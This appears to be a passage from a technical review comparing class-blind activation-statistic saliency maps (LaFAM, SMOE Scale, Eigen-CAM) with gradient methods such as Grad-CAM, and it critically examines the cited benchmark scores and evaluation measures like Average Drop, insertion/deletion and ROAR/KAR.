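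Wrong predictions may explain part of the difference between the datasets. The network can predict only ImageNet's labels, and Grad-CAM draws its map for whichever label the network predicts. In one PASCAL VOC photograph the network labelled a bicycle "prison", and Grad-CAM missed the bicycle. In an ImageNet photograph it labelled a bee "daisy", and LaFAM marked the bee while Grad-CAM did not. The pointing game counts that as a failure for Grad-CAM, even though a map for "daisy" ought to mark the flower. Separate scores for correctly classified images would remove this problem, but Karjauv and Albayrak do not report them.

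The mass and sparseness scores also depend on how each method scales its map. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets whole regions to zero, whereas min-max scaling sets only the darkest cell of LaFAM's map to zero. Karjauv and Albayrak suggest that LaFAM's low sparseness may reflect a broader range of learned features. That may be true in crowded scenes, but on ImageNet-S, 54% of LaFAM's brightness falls outside the object, compared with 50% of Grad-CAM's.

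The main limitation is the choice of images. Karjauv and Albayrak discarded every image whose mask contained more than one class, which removed the case where a map that ignores class is bound to fail. Suppose LaFAM puts 46% of its value on the object, its average on ImageNet-S, and a second object of another class appears in the background, equally bright in the map. If the rest of the map stays the same, the share on the requested object drops to about 32%, and the brightest point is as likely to be on the wrong object as on the right one. They also show several photographs of two objects, where LaFAM highlights both, and count this as an advantage. It is an advantage for someone who wants to know everything the layer responded to, but it would count as an error in a test of locating a single class.

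LaFAM did better against RELAX, a method for networks without class labels. RELAX covers the image with random masks and weights each mask by how similar the network's output for the masked image is to its output for the whole image. On two self-supervised networks, SimCLR and SwAV, LaFAM scored higher in all 24 comparisons. In the ImageNet-S pointing game, it scored 92.14 against 88.29 on SimCLR and 89.90 against 85.47 on SwAV. RELAX also needed 2,048 masked runs per image. Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge that more masks with smaller cells could improve RELAX. They did not apply a gradient method to these networks, so the results provide little evidence about how LaFAM compares with gradient weighting.

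The same statistic also located objects better in SimCLR than in the supervised ResNet-50, with a mass accuracy on ImageNet-S of 53.32 compared with 45.89. How well an activation statistic locates objects therefore depends on both the statistic and how the network was trained.

*endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing classifiers of colonoscopy images, uses a narrower pointing test. An image counts as a failure if the network gives the lesion class a score of at least 0.90 but the brightest point of the map lies outside the lesion. The protocol compares Eigen-CAM with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM, and includes random maps and a bright spot at the centre as baselines. LaFAM's results lack such baselines, which matters because objects in photographs tend to be near the centre. Class-blindness should do less harm in this test than in a photograph of a cat and a dog, because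 there is only one class to locate.

### Retraining on masked images

Good location scores do not establish that the network uses the marked region. Mundhenk and colleagues tested this with ROAR and KAR on ImageNet, comparing their merged SMOE Scale map with Grad-CAM++ and three methods that carry gradients back to the pixels. The gradient heatmap is the gradient of the score. Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Each of these three methods also has a version with squared SmoothGrad, which averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image.

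As before, each sum covers five retrained networks, and the last column is the KAR sum minus the ROAR sum, apart from rounding.

| Map | KAR sum (higher is better) | ROAR sum (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.62 | 3.58 | 0.03 |
| Gradient heatmap | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| Guided Backprop | 3.60 | 3.57 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients, squared SmoothGrad | 3.56 | 2.68 | 0.88 |
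| Guided Backprop, squared SmoothGrad | 3.49 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| SMOE Scale | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Gradient heatmap, squared SmoothGrad | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SMOE Scale times Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

Mundhenk and colleagues describe SMOE Scale as similar to or better than popular fine-resolution gradient methods, which is mostly fair. It beats five of the six in the table and trails the sixth, the gradient heatmap with squared SmoothGrad, by 0.11, or about one percentage point of accuracy per retrained network.

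The paper's claim that SMOE Scale is better at finding the most salient positions is weaker. It is based on the KAR sums, where SMOE Scale scores 3.61 and the three SmoothGrad versions score between 3.49 and 3.56. But plain Integrated Gradients scores 3.62 on the same test, and its overall difference is almost zero. The KAR sums of all nine maps lie within 0.17 of each other, while the ROAR sums span 1.46, so nearly all of the final ranking comes from ROAR.

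They also call the product of SMOE Scale and Grad-CAM++ the most accurate method they tested. Its lead over the top gradient method is 0.03, or 0.3 points per network, with no repeated runs to show how much such scores vary. The SmoothGrad scores came from networks trained by another group, which adds another source of variation. The product and the top gradient method are best regarded as tied.

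This table does not test a third claim. The abstract recommends SMOE Scale over Guided Backprop as the source of fine detail for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and calls the results demonstrably superior. To support that claim, the table would need a row for Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM++.

Grad-CAM++ on its own beats SMOE Scale on both sums, although its map has only 49 values and SMOE Scale merges five layers. This surprised Mundhenk and colleagues. A likely reason is that ImageNet photographs usually contain one large object, so its rough location helps more than a precise outline. As in LaFAM's tests, the class-blind map scores slightly below the gradient map.

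### Recent scores for Eigen-CAM

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and recent comparisons mostly use insertion, deletion and Average Drop instead. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, compared Eigen-CAM with several gradient methods on 500 random ImageNet images and 500 photographs of flowers. The table shows results for three of the methods they compared.

| Network and images | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average Drop, % (lower is better) | Average Increase, % (higher is better) |
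|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 54.1 | 7.9 |
| | XGrad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.122 | 64.9 | 5.9 |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.458 | 0.088 | 56.0 | 5.8 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.097 | 52.8 | 10.8 |
| | XGrad-CAM | 0.444 | 0.184 | 59.0 | 3.6 |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.526 | 0.092 | 49.0 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | Grad-CAM | 0.513 | 0.259 | 33.0 | 11.1 |
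| | XGrad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.318 | 62.6 | 4.2 |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.534 | 0.288 | 31.3 | 3.8 |

Neither Grad-CAM nor Eigen-CAM is consistently better. Eigen-CAM has slightly better deletion scores on ImageNet, but the gaps of 0.005 are about as large as the standard errors. Its insertion score on ResNet-50 is 0.050 lower than Grad-CAM's, a gap nearly four times the standard error of either score. Its deletion score is also clearly worse on flowers. Average Increase is the only measure on which Grad-CAM leads in all three settings.

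The XGrad-CAM rows are a reason to be cautious about all of these gaps. XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM should produce the same map at the last layer of ResNet-50, yet their Average Drops on ImageNet differ by 11 points in the table. The difference between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which replaces gradient weights with a singular vector, is only 2 points. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* leaves XGrad-CAM out of its ResNet results because the two maps should be the same. The programs may have read the activations at slightly different places, such as before and after the last ReLU, or scaled the maps differently.

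*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) also reports different scores for the two methods on ResNet-50. XGrad-CAM has an Average Drop of 22.5%, which is lower, and therefore better, than Grad-CAM's 26.3%. The other paper reports 54.1% for Grad-CAM on the same network and dataset.

Grad-CAM has a modest lead in a broader comparison. *NObSP* (2026) tests six datasets and four networks, with about 200 images for each combination. Its deletion score, on which higher is better, is measured by removing contiguous patches rather than single pixels. Average scores were 0.606 for Grad-CAM, 0.597 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.572 for Eigen-CAM. *NObSP*'s own method scored 0.594, so bias toward that method is not an obvious explanation for Grad-CAM's lead.

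These results are consistent with Muhammad and Yeasin's finding that Eigen-CAM produced better boxes than Grad-CAM on five networks, because a box that covers the whole object can score well even if the network relied on only part of it. Eigen-CAM has not shown the same advantage in tests of what the network uses. Its scores may also depend on whether the software centres the activations first.

### Computation and memory

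SMOE Scale, including the rescaling and merging, adds 0.3% to 1.0% to the computation needed to classify an image with ResNet-50, while a full backward pass adds at least 100%. Mundhenk and colleagues calculate from these figures that their method is 97 to 344 times faster than a single backward pass, and 1,456 to 5,181 times faster than SmoothGrad with 15 copies.

Those ratios cover only the work added to the forward pass, which both kinds of map also need. Counting the forward pass as one unit of work, classifying and explaining an image takes about 1.01 units with SMOE Scale and 2 with one backward pass. SmoothGrad takes about 30 units because it needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its 15 copies. In total, SMOE Scale therefore takes roughly half the work of a plain gradient and a thirtieth of the work of SmoothGrad.

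The memory saving is larger. SMOE Scale needs 117 kilobytes to store five small maps and one temporary map. A backward pass normally has to keep the outputs of the layers it passes through. The outputs of the five layers that SMOE Scale uses total 2.3 million values, or 9.2 megabytes, and those layers are only a small part of the network's 50.

Grad-CAM avoids most of this computation because it backpropagates only to the layer it explains. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, it doesn't need a backward pass, because its channel weights are the classifier's own. Weighting and adding the maps takes about 100,000 multiplications (49 × 2,048) and as many additions. That is about a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for SMOE Scale, which performs most of its operations on the large early layers. Eigen-CAM also needs more arithmetic than Grad-CAM at this layer, because comparing every pair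 of positions takes about 5 million multiplications before the decomposition starts.

LaFAM saves only the multiplications, a difference too small to notice on a phone. Dekdegue and colleagues measured 0.028 seconds per ImageNet image for Grad-CAM, so a faster statistic could save at most that. Score-CAM also avoids gradients but took 4.04 seconds, so a gradient-free method is not reliably faster.

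Using activation statistics instead of gradients saves more computation for maps of early layers, because a gradient has to travel back through most of the network to reach them. Activation statistics also work in software that can run a network forward but not backward. Ordinary CAM works there too if the network ends in global average pooling, so an activation statistic has the advantage only on networks with a different ending.

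### When gradients mislead

A gradient measures how the score responds to a small change. Eshghi and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as how much a feature contributed, and that gradients can vanish, saturate or become noisy in shallow layers. Saturation is easy to reproduce with two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the score

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

which rises with the evidence until the two activations add up to 1 and then stays at 1. If both activations are 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM draws a blank map. Removing one activation at a time has no effect either, so Ablation-CAM would also give both a weight of zero. But removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. A mean or a maximum would mark both features correctly. It would also have marked them if the score had fallen with the evidence instead of rising.

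Gradients cannot be saturated or noisy at the last layer of ResNet-50, because the score before softmax is a linear function of the feature maps there, so the gradient is the same for every image. Saturation and noise can be problems at earlier layers and in networks like VGG16, which have several fully connected layers between the feature maps and the score. Draelos and Carin's objection that averaging gradients can highlight positions that contributed nothing applies to the same layers and networks.

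The scores in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, which cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, fit this account.

| Method | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: Average Drop | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.56 | 66.42 | 48.48 | 32.99 |
| XGrad-CAM | 14.95 | 73.84 | same as Grad-CAM | same as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.60 | 32.88 | 53.51 | 12.82 |
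| Score-CAM | 47.00 | 26.13 | 54.16 | 8.61 |

Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 27 points at insertion on VGG16 but by only 6 on ResNet-50. The networks differ in more than their gradients, so gradients may not fully explain this difference. XGrad-CAM, whose weights in theory come closer to the class score, does worse than Grad-CAM on VGG16. Grad-CAM++, which ignores negative gradients, does much better. Grad-CAM also improved in Dong and colleagues' segmentation tests when they dropped negative gradients.

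Noise in the faint parts of the map seems to matter less. Dekdegue and colleagues argue that gradient maps contain false activations in the background, and they remove the lowest 10% of values from the Grad-CAM map before combining it with Score-CAM's. In a simple sum of the two maps, this step lowered the Average Drop from 17.96% to 17.10%. Weighting the two maps by the class score they preserve, without removing any values, lowered it to 15.26%. In the full method, removing half of the values gave a worse result than removing none. The small gain from cleaning suggests that noise is not the main fault of gradient maps.

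Most tests of activation statistics have used networks where the case against gradients is weakest. The results for LaFAM and SMOE Scale, and the recent Eigen-CAM scores from Sahar and colleagues, all come from ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, which both end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Activation statistics would have a better chance of outperforming gradients in a comparison on VGG16 or in the middle layers of ResNet-50.

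### Evidence from channel pruning

Channel pruning provides a way to compare activation statistics with gradients without looking at saliency maps. Engineers remove whole channels to make a network smaller, and they want to remove the ones that affect its performance least. They can measure this effect directly by deleting one channel at a time and recording how much the network's loss (its error on training examples) changes. This is too slow for a large network, so they look for a measure that is faster to compute and ranks the channels in the same order. Activation statistics and gradients are both candidates.

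Molchanov and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Among other criteria, they ranked channels by the mean and standard deviation of their activations, and by gradient times activation:

$$|\Delta C_k| \approx \left|\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial C}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\right|$$

where C is the loss. The right-hand side estimates the cost of setting channel k to zero by assuming that the loss changes along a straight line. Gradient times activation followed the measured costs more closely than the activation statistics did, and it also produced better pruned networks on photographs of birds and flowers.

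A likely reason is that a strongly active channel contributes little if the next layer gives it a small weight. Mean activation still ranks such a channel near the top, while gradient times activation accounts for the weight.

Pruning averages over many images and classes, whereas a saliency map explains one class in one image. Pruning should therefore be an easier test for a statistic that ignores class, because a channel that matters for any class is worth keeping. The statistics still came second. The straight-line estimate also has a weakness, which is that it fails when the score is saturated. In the earlier example, it predicts no change when both activations are removed, although the score falls from 1 to 0.

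The pruning result supports using the product of gradient and activation rather than the gradient alone. Grad-CAM forms a similar product when it multiplies each channel weight by the feature map, and at the last layer of ResNet-50 the two products are identical. If the channel weight is an activation statistic instead, the product depends only on activations and includes no gradient.

### Scores that a meaningless map can win

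Some of the measures in these comparisons can give good scores to uninformative maps. Fake-CAM, the mock method that revealed this flaw in Average Drop, produces a map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner. On ResNet-50 its Average Drop was 0.38%, compared with 8.61% for Score-CAM, the best real method in the test. Fake-CAM also had the best Average Increase, at 47.5%, because a tiny change to an image raises the model's confidence about as often as it lowers it.

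The published description of Fake-CAM nearly describes LaFAM. It gives every channel the same weight, one divided by the number of channels, at every position except the corner. Summing the feature maps with these weights would give the plain channel mean, not a map of ones. The tests must have used the map of ones, since Fake-CAM's brightness score is 100%. The resemblance is still a reason for caution, because a class-blind map with a bright background can gain on Average Drop in the same way as Fake-CAM.

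Insertion scores can also be misleading. On VGG16, Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM at insertion, 35.7 to 19.6, even though a constant map doesn't rank the pixels at all. Fake-CAM did do worse at deletion, where lower is better, scoring 32.9 against Grad-CAM's 11.1.

ADCC, the proposed replacement, is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

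Coherency is the correlation between the map of the original image and the map of the image after masking, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the map's overall brightness, and it counts against the map. ADCC is a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of its terms is low, so Fake-CAM's complexity of 100% reduces its score to almost zero. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM have Average Drops of 33%, 13% and 9%, but their complexities are 22%, 44% and 42%. Their ADCC scores are closer, at 75.3, 75.9 and 78.1, because the brighter maps of Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM offset most of their advantage in Average Drop.

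The same concern applies to the method that Sahar and colleagues propose. On ResNet-50, it beats the best rival scores only slightly on insertion (0.530 against 0.523) and deletion (0.084 against 0.088), but its Average Drop is 19.1%, less than half of the best rival's 41.2%. A brighter map could produce this pattern, and a score such as ADCC would help to rule that out.

Researchers can also design a formula for a particular measure. In *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches through formulas for channel weights and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. They ran it with VGG16 on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and searched for formulas with a low Average Drop. Grad-CAM's weights scored 30.4%. When the program could use only gradients, its best formula set all negative weights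 to zero and scored 20.5%. When it could also use the weights of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, its best formula added the two together and scored 15.6%.

Setting negative weights to zero can only make a map brighter before rescaling, so part of the first improvement may have the same cause as Fake-CAM's success. The search did not include the mean, variance or sparsity of a feature map. Adding them would be an easy way to test whether any of these statistics improves a formula that already contains gradients.

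The method that overlaps best with an object may also not be the best at finding what affects the network's output, because a map can cover the whole object and still rank the decisive details too low. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM overlapped best with the object masks on photographs of birds and pets. On birds, however, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.426, compared with 0.164 for the paper's own method, which marks edges and small parts.

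The size of the removed region also affects the scores. An earlier version of the *NObSP* evaluation changed individual pixels and measured how well the map predicted the change in the network's output. Every method scored close to zero, probably because a map with one value per large block can't predict the effect of a single pixel. This is why the later version removes patches.

Both gradient-based and statistics-based maps also assume that a cell of the last grid describes the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by gradually changing an image until the activations at one chosen cell approached zero, and recording which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid mostly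 matched the pixels beneath them in a shallow network but depended on the centre of the face in deeper ones. These are individual examples, and the pixels that most easily reduce a cell's activations may not be the ones that produced them. Still, they suggest that a bright cell can highlight the wrong part of the image even when its weight is right.

### Randomising the network's weights

A weight-randomisation check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The evaluator replaces trained weights with random numbers, usually starting at the output and working back towards the image, and redraws the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the randomised part of the network had learned.

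The first step randomizes the final classifier's weights but leaves every feature map unchanged, so LaFAM, SMOE Scale and Eigen-CAM produce exactly the same maps for a trained classifier and for one that labels images at random. CAM and Grad-CAM maps change at this step because their channel weights come from the randomized layer.

The maps can change only when the randomisation reaches the convolutional layers. Even then, they could still look similar, since random filters can also respond more strongly to a textured object than to a plain background. Comparing the trained and randomised maps against object masks would show how much of a statistic's localisation score comes from learning. The LaFAM and SMOE Scale experiments used random masks and rival methods for comparison, but not a network with random filters.
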